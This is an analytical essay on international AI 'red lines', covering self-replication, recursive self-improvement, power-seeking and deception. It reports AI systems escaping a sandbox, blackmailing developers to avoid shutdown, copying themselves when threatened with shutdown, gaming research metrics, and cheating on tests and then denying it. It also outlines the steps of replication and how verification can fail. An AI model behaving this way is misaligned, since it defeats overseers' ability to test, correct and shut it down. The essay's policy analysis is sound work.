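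The signatories demand an international agreement on "clear and verifiable red lines" that is in operation, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. The organisers offer ten examples of what it might contain. Six limit how people use AI:

- letting AI decide on nuclear launches or other critical nuclear commands
- using weapons that kill people "without meaningful human control"
- social scoring and mass surveillance
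- deceiving users into thinking they are talking to a human
- generating child sexual abuse material or manipulating minors
- manipulating large populations with systems more persuasive than human experts.

The other four concern cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, self-replication and systems that people could not immediately shut down after losing control of them.

Three of those last four overlap with the Beijing list, but differences in wording change what they prohibit. The scientists in Beijing wrote that no system should "be able to" carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks by itself. The Global Call's example forbids the "uncontrolled release" of agents able to disrupt critical infrastructure. A laboratory that built such an agent and kept it contained would breach the Beijing line but comply with the Global Call's. The Global Call's version permits more, but a rival could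 observe a breach much more easily, because a release is usually public and an experiment inside a company is not.

The two texts also treat self-improvement differently, although the Global Call's organisers cite the scientists' consensus as the basis for their example. The Beijing line requires human "approval and assistance". The later Global Call requires only "explicit human authorization", and only for systems that can "significantly" improve themselves. If a company approved a research project and left its AI agents to carry it out alone, the Beijing line would forbid this because no human assisted, but the Global Call would allow it.

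The organisers decline to fix a list because they think scientists and diplomats should negotiate the definitions, and they want specialists in each field to write the proposals. They mention the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons as a model. In March 2026 it began listing ways people might misuse AI to make chemical weapons. Leaving the list open probably also helped to collect signatures, since somebody worried about engineered pandemics did not have to take a position on surveillance. But it also means a government can endorse the campaign without accepting any particular limit.

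The organisers say the same six areas of risk came up "independently" in every workshop they held after the launch, and they see this as a sign of convergence. But the workshops all had the same hosts and subject, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it sounds. Participants can also share a fear without knowing where the others would draw a line.

### Where the experts in London disagreed

One of these workshops is documented in detail. The Future Society, which helps run the Global Call, held it in London in December 2025 as part of its Athens Roundtable. The 76 experts discussed about twenty possible lines in seven areas. The organisers warn that although these ideas gathered notable support, they "do not represent full consensus among participants".

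On children, some participants wanted strict bans, while others feared that broad restrictions would violate children's freedom of expression or leave them unprepared for a world full of AI. On manipulation, they struggled to define "material", and several objected that companies could delay action forever by demanding numerical proof of harm. On autonomous weapons, several favoured the existing United Nations talks, but others doubted that a forum with so many undemocratic members would produce anything strong.

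The participants discussed an outright ban on systems that update themselves in real time. But they noted that AI systems were already helping to train other AI systems, and that this help grows gradually, so any limit on self-improvement would look arbitrary and be hard to defend politically. They expected governments to cite national security and claim that light supervision was enough.

There was more agreement about methods. Participants strongly supported independent testing before deployment and tamper-proof records of how developers train their systems. They also broadly agreed that the most practical route was to work through procurement rules, sector regulations and existing coalitions instead of waiting for an ambitious treaty. That view is striking because an organiser of the Global Call convened the meeting, ten weeks after the launch. If sympathetic experts talking in private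 did not expect a treaty soon, the end-of-2026 deadline was more a way of applying pressure than a forecast.

### How governments answered

The United States gave its first clear response two days after the launch, when Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the United Nations Security Council that it rejected efforts by international bodies to govern AI centrally. The campaigners had hoped that states would endorse some first red lines at an AI summit in Delhi in February 2026. In their own account of progress, they mention a workshop there but no endorsement.

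Officials spoke more urgently after AI systems began to break out of tests. In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that one of its models had escaped a sandbox, a closed-off test environment, and reached the AI company Hugging Face. *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) connects that incident with a 7 September speech by Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights. Türk asked the countries that develop AI or belong to its supply chains to agree on red lines. He said AI that escapes its testing environment, or blackmails developers to avoid being switched off, "is AI that is too powerful".

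An escape either happened or didn't, so Türk came closer than most officials to naming a usable limit. But he treated the escape as a sign of excessive power, which is a matter of degree. By his standard, developers had already crossed the line when he proposed it. A government adopting this standard would have to demand that developers withdraw existing systems or explain why the rule applied only to later ones.

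Two weeks later, the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, published a joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The version on the Finnish president's website had 22 signatures, representing 20 countries and the European Commission. The countries included Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore and South Africa, but not the United States or China. The leaders asked companies to test models before deployment and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also asked members of the United Nations to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

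The leaders named no threshold, and the only consequence they stated for crossing one is a meeting. A developer could cross a threshold and continue, as it could under the companies' own safety frameworks. A meeting could still be useful because governments would have to say whether they understood an event in the same way, and they now have no regular occasion to do that.

The United States and China took a separate step that same week. They had not held a dialogue on AI since Trump's return to office, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that they had agreed on a channel for handling AI-related incidents and would speed up work on military crisis communications.

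This is the only measure of the autumn that both rivals have publicly accepted. A working channel would let one government ask the other whether a strange event was a test, an accident or an attack before treating it as a breach. That matters because, in the repeated game of the previous section, a small rate of false alarms could destroy restraint. But neither government has announced what would count as a breach, so they have no agreed limit for the channel to protect.

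Within the United States, Trump chose voluntary commitments, signing an accord with AI companies on 29 September. Reuters reported in December that six of the companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year. These commitments are to the US government and give the Chinese government nothing to verify.

On 9 November, President Macron held a meeting in Paris about another text, with many of the leaders and executives joining by video. The Dutch government's page, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), lists nine countries as signatories, including France, Britain, Canada and Japan, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counted six countries and ten companies. By both accounts, the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

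The signatories promised common methods for evaluating advanced models, publication of non-sensitive results, and protection for whistleblowers. They named cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control as dangers, but set no limits on them. The French Center for AI Safety, another organiser of the Global Call, complained that the declaration was too weak.

In the firmest promise made in Paris, developers undertook to build "fail-safe mechanisms to shut down model operations within their control", even during training and internal use. The Global Call's corresponding example would ban the development of any system that people could not immediately stop after losing control of it. The Paris promise does not cover a model that copies itself to someone else's computers, because the copy is no longer within the developer's control.

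Ten days later, Trump and Xi met again at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Trump told the leaders there that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements", and that the United States would not allow anyone to stifle it. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) reports that he opposed "any form of robust regulation". *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026), from Turkey's state news agency Anadolu, gives the word as "globalist" rather than "robust".

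If Trump objects specifically to globalist regulation, he might still accept a bargain with China alone, whereas an objection to robust regulation would lead him to reject strict limits whoever wrote them. The incident channel fits the objection to globalist regulation better, though it places no limits on anyone. In the same speech Trump called the United States the world leader in AI, and the leading country usually has the most to lose from a common limit. The experiments with unequal payoffs suggest that an uneven burden of this kind can be enough to stop people from settling on an obvious answer.

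Xi told Trump that the two countries should coordinate against safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement on minimum guardrails, but Xinhua's report did not mention any. The Chinese foreign ministry's account also described no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

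### What "human control" leaves open

Nearly everyone in this record favours human control. Stubb, Støre and their co-signatories wrote that AI must remain under "human direction, oversight and control", and Xi used almost the same words. After Shenzhen, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Trump and Xi wanted humans "always" involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But Udinmwen (2026) observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how this would work.

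The phrase has some value. No government argues for the opposite, so a government that openly gave up control of an AI system would have to go back on its own statements. Taboos can begin this way. But a few borderline cases show that the phrase does little for mutual recognition.

In the first case, a model breaks out of a test and enters another company's computers before its developer notices and stops it. Türk would say the system was too powerful. The developer could reply that control worked, though late, because a human did stop it. Both would be using the phrase in an ordinary sense.

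When a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone can download and run the model, and the company can't switch those copies off. But a person operates each copy, so a government that favours open publication can say that humans remain in control. The Paris signatories did not settle this problem. In one sentence, they acknowledged both the danger of people removing a model's safeguards and the benefits of publishing weights.

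The third case is a laboratory where AI agents do nearly all the work of designing the next model and a researcher approves the result. The Global Call's wording would allow this, but the Beijing wording might not. Chinese and American officials could each promise human control and then disagree about whether the other country's leading laboratory was keeping the promise.

Even the name of the technology is unsettled. CBS News reported that, according to the White House, Trump and Xi had agreed in September to call it "super intelligence" instead of artificial intelligence. Two months later, in Xinhua's English account of the Shenzhen meeting, Xi still spoke of artificial intelligence. Many researchers reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than any human. A treaty limiting "superintelligence" could therefore ban machines that nobody has built yet or, in the White House's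 usage, limit every chatbot.

In Schelling's map game, the commanders who ordered their troops to the river could each see where it was. "Human control" is just as prominent, but the governments using the phrase have not said what it allows and what it rules out. The autumn's practical steps did more for observability, since incident reports, independent tests and a direct channel all help one party notice what another's systems are doing. These steps may in time help with recognition too. The Future Society's organisers argue that incident records can supply evidence for identifying and refining red lines, and governments that had judged a dozen real cases together would know much better what the others mean by "human control".

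### The end-of-2026 deadline

As of 5 December 2026, no government has announced an agreement of the kind the Global Call demanded, and none appears close with less than four weeks left before the deadline.

The organisers' suggested next steps also included an easier target. States could begin work by the end of 2026 on a General Assembly resolution that welcomed red lines and invited negotiations, or a group of willing governments could jointly launch talks on a treaty. The appeal by Stubb and Støre comes closest to the second option, but its signatories asked others to "explore" an institution and did not open negotiations. The Paris signatories were more tentative and agreed only to consider whether a mechanism for cooperating on incidents would help.

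The campaigners argue that smaller countries can proceed without the great powers, and point to the treaties banning landmines and nuclear weapons. Both treaties are binding and have many members. But no state with nuclear weapons has joined the nuclear ban, and restraint matters most in the countries with the most advanced AI. A coalition that includes the European Commission, Germany and Canada does have leverage that the nuclear ban's supporters lacked, because American and Chinese AI companies want to sell to its market. The Beijing and Venice scientists both proposed making market access conditional on meeting common standards. None of the governments' joint texts in the autumn of 2026 took up the idea.

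Britain now wants to bring international AI standards to the G20 group of large economies in 2027, as Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026) reported after the Paris meeting. The United States and China are both members, but any agreement there would come after the deadline.

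## Self-replication and self-improvement

The phrase "human control" is hardest to apply when AI systems make more AI systems. In Beijing, IDAIS covered self-copying and self-improvement with a single red line. The pairing goes back at least to the Asilomar AI Principles of 2017, which warned about both. It makes sense as a description of danger, because either process could leave the world with more AI than anyone had decided to build.

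Limits on self-replication and self-improvement are very different. A copy of an AI system is either running on a stranger's computer or it isn't, and governments have little to gain from letting that happen. Self-improvement has already begun, in small steps inside companies, and whoever does it fastest may win the AI race.

### The Fudan experiments

In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai announced that AI had already crossed the red line on self-replication. Their paper, *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024), describes tests of two systems built on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Anyone can download these models, which each have about 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). The researchers gave each system control of a computer, told it to make a running copy of itself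 there, and did not intervene. The Qwen system succeeded in nine of ten trials and the Llama system in five.

A trial succeeded if a second copy was running independently at the end. The failures suggest that this was harder than copying a folder. The Llama system sometimes didn't account for its copy needing a working model of its own. In one trial, a system treated its own model as a possible obstacle and shut it down, which ended the run.

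A few months later, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, extended the test to 32 systems and found that 11 could copy themselves. The success rate rose from 10 per cent for a model with 14 billion parameters, which can run on a personal computer, to 70 per cent for one with 123 billion. The researchers also built a scenario in which a system working on an unrelated task learned that people planned to shut it down, and they recorded a case in which it copied itself without being told to. This shows that such behaviour is possible, but not how often it would happen outside a scenario designed to provoke it.

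OpenAI and Google had recently reported that their own, stronger models could complete only a few of the subtasks involved in replication. The Fudan researchers thought the difference might come from the software that connects a model to a computer, and they complained that the companies had not described theirs in enough detail for anyone to check.

The main dispute is over whether copying files already on the computer counts as replication. In the 2024 trials, each system started in a folder that contained its own code and weights, and the copy ran on the same machine. Pan and colleagues deny that this was "a simple copy-and-paste". The copy had to run as a working service, survive without the original and be able to copy itself in turn. A sceptic can reply that the experimenters had supplied everything hard to get, including the weights, a powerful computer and permission to use it. The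 experimenters used downloadable models because a "copy" of a system that depends on OpenAI's servers would stop working as soon as OpenAI switched those servers off. To replicate independently, a closed model would first have to steal its own weights.

Fudan has the stronger argument on the literal wording. The scientists in Beijing wrote "be able to", which covers a system that can copy itself when told to. But this is more a problem with the wording than with the systems. Millions of developers use these models and nobody can recall them, so rivals can't expect each other to stop short of the ability to self-copy. A red line on replication now has to limit conduct, as the World Economic Forum article already does with its example of a system "engaging in unauthorized self-replication".

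### Which step is the crossing?

*RepliBench*, a set of tests the UK AI Security Institute published in 2025, uses a more demanding idea of replication. A system would need four abilities to spread across the internet: obtaining its own weights from wherever its developer keeps them, installing itself on new computers, finding the money or computing power to keep its copies running, and persisting, which means keeping its access to those computers and staying out of human control for long periods. The Fudan systems had mainly shown the second ability.

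The institute tested parts of each ability in simulated settings. According to the paper on *RepliBench*, the strongest model was Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of 20 kinds of task, and on the hardest versions of 9 of them. All the models failed the identity checks that financial services use, and they struggled to set up lasting copies. The institute did not claim that a model able to do every part could combine them.

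AI models' success rate on the UK AI Security Institute's self-replication tests rose from under 5 per cent in 2023 to over 60 per cent in 2025, according to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* noted that the institute still thought models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, and had no evidence of any trying to replicate spontaneously.

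In 2026, the AI safety group Palisade Research tested more of the steps together. In its experiments, AI agents broke into remote computers and copied themselves onto them, sometimes across national borders. The website Live in the Future reports that leading models' success rate rose from 6 to 81 per cent in a year. These tests and the institute's measure different things, so their figures can't be read as a single trend, but both show that models' inability to copy themselves is becoming a weak safeguard.

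Outside experiments, there still seems to be no public case of an AI system making a lasting copy of itself against its operator's wishes. The closest is the OpenAI model's escape in July 2026, which Stanciuc reported, but that was a break-in, which does not require the model to copy itself. A model can do damage on other people's computers while its weights stay on its developer's servers, so a ban on replication is incomplete in Altman's sense.

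In principle, any of the four steps could count as crossing the red line. The theft of weights is a clear event, but it would be visible mostly to the developer, and a rival government would learn only what the developer disclosed. The step also doesn't apply to models whose weights are public, so a line there would restrict only companies that keep their weights secret. The experiments with unequal payoffs suggest that rivals have trouble settling on a rule whose burden is so uneven.

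Money is a poor marker because a copy on a hijacked computer doesn't need to pay for hosting. To use persistence as a marker, negotiators would have to say how many hours or days a copy may survive, and the copy might spread before anyone could confirm that it had passed that limit.

A workable rule for the second step would be that no AI system may start a copy of itself on a computer whose owner has not agreed to run it. The owner's consent makes a difference in kind between the forbidden act and the thousands of copies that companies start every day to serve their customers. The rule would also allow the Fudan experiment, because the researchers owned the machine and asked for the copy.

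Such a rule would do fairly well on mutual recognition, because computer owners everywhere understand the difference between a program they installed and one that got in without permission. Observability depends on the model's size. Pan and colleagues used a server with eight specialised chips to run two full copies of a 70-billion-parameter system, and the owner of such a server might notice unauthorised use. A 14-billion-parameter model could run unnoticed on a home computer, though it could also do less harm.

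Even if someone finds a copy, it might be unclear who was responsible. If a copy of a Chinese model turned up on an American hospital's server, the model might have spread by itself, or a criminal anywhere in the world might have downloaded it and told it to spread. The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed to in September would be useful in such a case.

The main advantage of this red line is that governments and companies have little reason to cross it. In the repeated game set out earlier, detection matters only if a party gains from crossing the line unseen. Nobody controls a rogue copy, so a government that releases one gains no lead over its rival and may be the first to be harmed. Some parties could still have a reason to cross. A military might want a cyberweapon that spreads by itself, and a company in a hurry might save money on the security that keeps its models from escaping.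 But negligence is easier to deal with than deliberate cheating, because a careless party has no reason to resist help.

Companies have meanwhile made self-replication less prominent as a red line. Pan and colleagues wrote in 2025 that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all placed it at the highest level of risk. According to Live in the Future, Anthropic has since removed it from the triggers for its strictest safeguards, and OpenAI has reclassified it as a subject for research. There may be sound reasons for these changes, since the UK institute said the effects of replication could range from a nuisance like spam to costly cyberattacks. But if a country's own leading companies no longer treat replication as a separate danger, rival countries have less reason to expect its government to do so.

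### "Explicit human approval and assistance"

The Beijing red line permits AI systems to copy or improve themselves with "explicit human approval and assistance". This can mean either that a human must both approve and assist, or that one of the two is enough. The readings give the same answer when a human does both or neither, but differ when a human does only one.

| Case | Approval | Assistance | If both are required | If either is enough |
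| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Engineers install a model on a thousand of their company's servers | Yes | Yes | Allowed | Allowed |
| A researcher orders a system to copy itself, then leaves it alone | Yes | No | Forbidden | Allowed |
| A system tricks someone into opening an account that its copy will use | No | Yes | Forbidden | Allowed |
| An escaped system copies itself onto a computer it has broken into | No | No | Forbidden | Forbidden |

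Requiring both is the more natural reading, and it stops the trick in the third row. But it would also forbid the Fudan experiment, which is the kind of test the same scientists wanted developers to carry out. It might forbid ordinary business too, since a customer who asks for a team of AI agents approves the extra copies but does not help start them.

The clause also doesn't specify whose approval counts. As worded, it would accept a criminal's explicit instruction to a model to spread. It presumably means approval from someone with a right to decide, but that could be the developer, the owner of the computer or a government regulator, and these may disagree. For copying, the consent of the computer's owner seems the best choice, because owners are easy to identify and the harm begins on their machines.

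Another difficulty is that the wording combines permission with "be able to", although permission applies to particular acts and ability is a lasting property of a system. A technical lock could reconcile the two, for example by preventing a system from copying itself until a person enters a key. Inspectors could test such a lock, but if the weights were published, anyone who downloaded them could remove it.

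The clause works much worse for self-improvement than for copying. A person who approves a copy knows what will exist afterwards, because the copy has the same abilities as the original, but nobody knows a successor's abilities until it has been trained and tested. The clause also sets no minimum for assistance, so it covers both a scientist who designs every experiment and one who restarts a crashed server while AI agents do the science.

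### From writing code to choosing experiments

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do more of that research. AI's share of the work has grown gradually. In January, *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop held by a Georgetown University research centre, already described AI as an increasingly integral part of research at leading companies. In May, Claude wrote 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase, according to the technology magazine Stuff, although the company said of recursive self-improvement that "we are not there yet".

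AI has moved from writing code to checking it, and from short tasks to long ones. In 2022, leading models succeeded about half the time at tasks that would take a skilled person about 30 seconds. That task length rose to 40 minutes in 2024 and 12 hours by early 2026. *Automating AI Research* (2026), an issue of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's newsletter Import AI, cites these figures from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

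Agents can now also run experiments by themselves when given a number to improve. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists several cases in which agents beat human experts at such tasks, such as making small language models train faster. For a harder test, the researchers took the central questions of two unpublished papers, gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 with six days and $3,000 of model use, and asked the papers' authors to grade the results.

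The agents did all the engineering without help, but the graders scored both papers as clear rejections, at 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours. When automated reviewers criticised a paper, the agent added caveats instead of rethinking the design, and both agents finished with more than half their budget unspent. Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. But a repeat of one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in nearly all the same ways.

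*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI that gave the agents a clearer target. Two models each had 3,000 hours on specialised chips to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain after the testers adjusted for its slower training, and seems to have done so by adapting older methods. Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. It reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and wrote in its notes that it did this "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

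Two newer models did better, probably because their training data included the human paper, but neither fully matched it. METR found a similar weakness in November. It asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

These results suggest a possible boundary between carrying out research and deciding what research to do. AI is good at carrying out research but still poor at choosing it, so a rule that left the choice to humans would burden companies little today. But the boundary may not last long. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's own account of its tests, reports that these abilities are also becoming harder to measure.

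The boundary is also less sharp than it looks. Epoch AI has divided the research work of an AI company into more than sixty tasks and rated each from 0 to 5 for how far AI has automated it. Each task can rise five steps, so more than 300 small steps separate a laboratory with no automation from a fully automated one. A negotiator could not answer Schelling's question, "If not here, where?", when proposing to stop at any one of these steps.

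### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

If companies speed up AI research gradually, the obvious alternative is to limit the speed. The best evidence on whether anyone could check such a limit comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had more access than any foreign inspector is likely to get soon. It spent eleven weeks at the company with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on computing power, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

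METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The estimate drew on a combined score from many benchmarks, which had risen 1.9 times as fast as before. That ratio fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent.

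A company can therefore double its pace while AI still fails to complete a good research project alone in the best published tests. A red line against fully automated research would have allowed all of that acceleration.

The estimate's range matters as much as its central value. If two countries had agreed that no laboratory may let AI more than double its pace, METR could not have said with any confidence whether Anthropic had exceeded the limit, even after eleven weeks inside the building. Inspectors working this close to their threshold would raise many false alarms, and the repeated game allowed almost none when the temptation to cheat was large.

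Anthropic's statements show the same problem. In August, it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just under two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

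A company that measures itself against its own limit, with several defensible methods to choose from, can easily settle on one that puts it just inside the limit without anyone lying. In May, METR had already reviewed an earlier Anthropic report and found that the evidence did not adequately support the company's conclusion, partly because it relied on a small survey of staff (METR, 2026).

AI could also improve considerably during an eleven-week visit. In METR's earlier data, the length of task that AI can complete doubled every four months. At that rate, the tasks would be about one and a half times as long by the end of the visit as at the start, and the inspector's earlier findings would be out of date.

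The redactions are a bigger obstacle for rivals. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That fear is reasonable, but it means that the facts an inspector needs to verify a limit on self-improvement are often those a competitor would most like to steal. A nuclear inspector can count missiles without learning how to build them, but it is much harder to judge how much AI has sped up a laboratory's research without seeing what the laboratory has discovered.

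Outsiders who rely on published documents see even less. In July, OpenAI advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later stages of training a smaller model, Luna, and had saved its researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues noticed that the 81-page system card, the document in which OpenAI describes the models and their risks, did not mention this. OpenAI had publicized the fact itself, but a company that wanted to hide it could simply say nothing. A state that hoped to deter a rival's self-improvement project by threatening to sabotage it would face the same difficulty.

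### The call for a common threshold

AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), written with the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, asks governments to limit recursive self-improvement "until it can be done safely". The three groups, which had already worked on AI red lines, published it on 24 September 2026, during the United Nations General Assembly. They complain that companies now set, measure and judge their own limits, and they want governments to use those limits as the basis for a "common, independently verified threshold".

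The request includes proposals for making a threshold work. An independent authority would require developers to show that their most capable systems are safe, including systems they use only internally. Auditors would decide what to test and could publish their findings without the company's permission. Governments would prepare ways to shut systems down in a crisis and would open negotiations on international thresholds immediately. By 28 September, 22 organisations and nine individuals had signed, none of them a leading AI developer.

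Including internal use is an important improvement on many earlier proposals, because a company could automate its research with a model it never released. The right to publish would have changed what the public learned from METR's visit, but it would also make companies more reluctant to open their files.

The groups don't say where the threshold should be, and companies' existing limits give them little to build on. Anthropic has discussed its progress in terms of a factor of two. The forecasting company FutureSearch notes that Google's documentation for its Gemini 4 Argon model lists separate thresholds for automating AI research and for accelerating it, neither of which has been reached. A laboratory could automate a lot of work without speeding up much, or speed up a lot by automating a few bottlenecks. Governments would have to decide whether they feared automation or acceleration before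 they could write a common rule.

A limit of twice the baseline pace of progress is the most likely to work as a focal point. Two is a round number, companies and critics already talk about it, and a negotiator can defend "no more than twice as fast" more easily than 1.7 times. But the parties could disagree about which baseline to use. If it were each laboratory's own pace in 2024, a Chinese laboratory that had progressed slowly that year would reach its limit at a pace that an American one had long exceeded.

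A limit that applies "until it can be done safely" also needs somebody to decide when it ends. Brakel (2026), speaking for the Future of Life Institute, a signatory, similarly says in *We must pressure AI companies* that companies should hold back until researchers have worked out how to make self-improvement safe. He also wants countries to invest in hardware that could verify a future agreement between the United States and China. That sequence is realistic, but it implies that the two countries could not yet check each other's compliance with the limit he wants immediately.

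In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI developers made a more modest request, urging the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026). Import AI reported that the signatories included chief scientists of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They wanted the option to slow down but did not specify what would trigger it, so governments would still have to draw a line before using that option.

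### Where a line on self-improvement could go

The simplest rule would ban companies from using AI in AI research at all. Like Schelling's "no gas", this is a total ban, but it would not work. Every leading laboratory would break it on the first day, and inspectors would have to stop programmers from using tools that anyone can buy.

A rule that a human must always be in the research loop would be satisfied by one tired employee who approves whatever the agents propose. The rule seems to mark a difference in kind, since a laboratory either has people in its research process or has none. But whereas any use of gas breaches a "no gas" rule, this rule forbids only the removal of every human, so even a small amount of the safeguard counts as compliance.

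Companies would be strongly tempted to reduce the human role to that point. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* observes that they have major incentives to take humans out of the loop, because automating first could give them a decisive advantage. From outside, a laboratory where people direct the research would look the same as one where they only sign off on it, since both could have similar buildings and electricity bills and the same number of staff.

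Drafters could instead require "meaningful" human involvement, as campaigners do for autonomous weapons. That would close the loophole, but "meaningful" is a matter of degree, so the rule would lose its only advantage. Anthropic's June paper *When AI Builds Itself* has the same problem. The Boston Global Forum's *When Intelligence Builds Itself* summarises it as saying that self-improvement begins when systems can build their successors "with little human input", and two governments could disagree for years about what counts as "little".

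A rule that only humans may choose which experiments to run comes closer to the present limits of AI, because it would keep people in the part of the work where they still have better judgement. But an agent could draft ten experiments, rank them and recommend the first. A researcher who agreed would satisfy the rule, even though the AI had done most of the selection. Outsiders could not tell how often the researcher disagreed, but an inspector with access to the laboratory's records could count.

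The easiest limit to check may be a narrow one that forbids starting a training run for a new model without an order signed by a named person. This keeps "explicit human approval" from the Beijing line and drops "assistance". Compliance would depend on a single event, a missing signature would be a clear breach, and somebody would be answerable for every new model. Inspectors would need access to the laboratory's records, but they would not need to know what the research had found. The rule would also be easy to obey, so there would be little reason to cheat. But a company could sign every order and still let AI agents design everything that followed, even if that made development two or ten times faster.

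## Power-seeking and deception

Two of the Beijing red lines concern how a finished AI system behaves, which can't be learned from a signed order showing who started its training run. One forbids AI systems to "take actions to unduly increase" their power and influence. The other forbids systems that can consistently mislead their designers or regulators about whether they could or would cross the other red lines. Together they describe what many researchers fear most, a system that gathers the means to act on its own and hides that it is doing so, but both lines are very hard to apply.

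### How much power is undue?

The word "unduly" implies that some gain in power is acceptable, as it must be for ordinary tasks. A company that asks an agent to run an advertising campaign, for example, gives it a budget and an audience. The scientists in Beijing did not say whether to measure the gain against what the operator permitted, what the task needed or what the law allows, and these standards can lead to different judgments. An agent that borrows a colleague's password to fix an urgent fault exceeds its permission but gains little power, while one that buys up a competitor's suppliers on its operator's orders may break no rule and gain a great deal.

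Influence is even harder to assess. An inspector can count money, passwords and computing power, but a chatbot that millions of people consult before an election has influence without having done anything to get it. Since the line covers only "actions", that chatbot probably complies. If it also flatters its users and they come back more often, its compliance is less clear. The flattery may result from training in which people rated flattering answers highly, and nobody could say whether it was an action "to" increase influence.

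It is also unclear whose power counts. A trading agent makes its bank richer but owns nothing itself. The bank would say that the agent had gained no power, while a foreign government might see little difference between the agent gaining power and the bank gaining it.

*Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, a sympathetic summary on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, describes the scientists as wanting to prohibit systems that "can" seek power. That wording changes the red line from a limit on what systems do to a limit on what they are able to do. It would ban most useful agents, because customers pay for agents that can open accounts and spend money.

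### Why the deception line depends on the others

The IDAIS red line on deception is defined by a system's effect on the people responsible for it, and does not mention lying or intent. Inspectors therefore don't have to work out what the system was trying to do, but the line could also cover a system that confuses its designers by accident.

Requiring intent would exclude accidents, but somebody would then have to establish the purpose of a false output. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, July 2026) reports that all five models tested by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most did not admit it when asked. A false denial could be part of a plan to escape correction, or an answer that training happened to reward. The deception line would not apply in either case, because cheating on a test is not one of the four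 acts listed before that line.

The vagueness of the other four lines therefore makes the deception line vague too. For example, regulators cannot tell whether they have misunderstood how likely a system is to seek undue power until they agree on what "undue" means.

A breach of the line on deception would also hide breaches of the other lines. Developers and inspectors learn what a system might do largely by testing it. If it can reliably appear weaker or better behaved than it is, they can no longer trust its test results on weapons, cyberattacks or self-copying. In one version of the repeated game, restraint was worthwhile only if the chance of detecting a crossing was at least 21 per cent. If inspectors started with a 30 per cent chance and a system fooled half of their tests, the chance would fall to 15 per cent, too low for restraint to be worthwhile. Each party in the game also knows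 when it has crossed the line, but a deceived developer doesn't, so its government could sincerely certify compliance.

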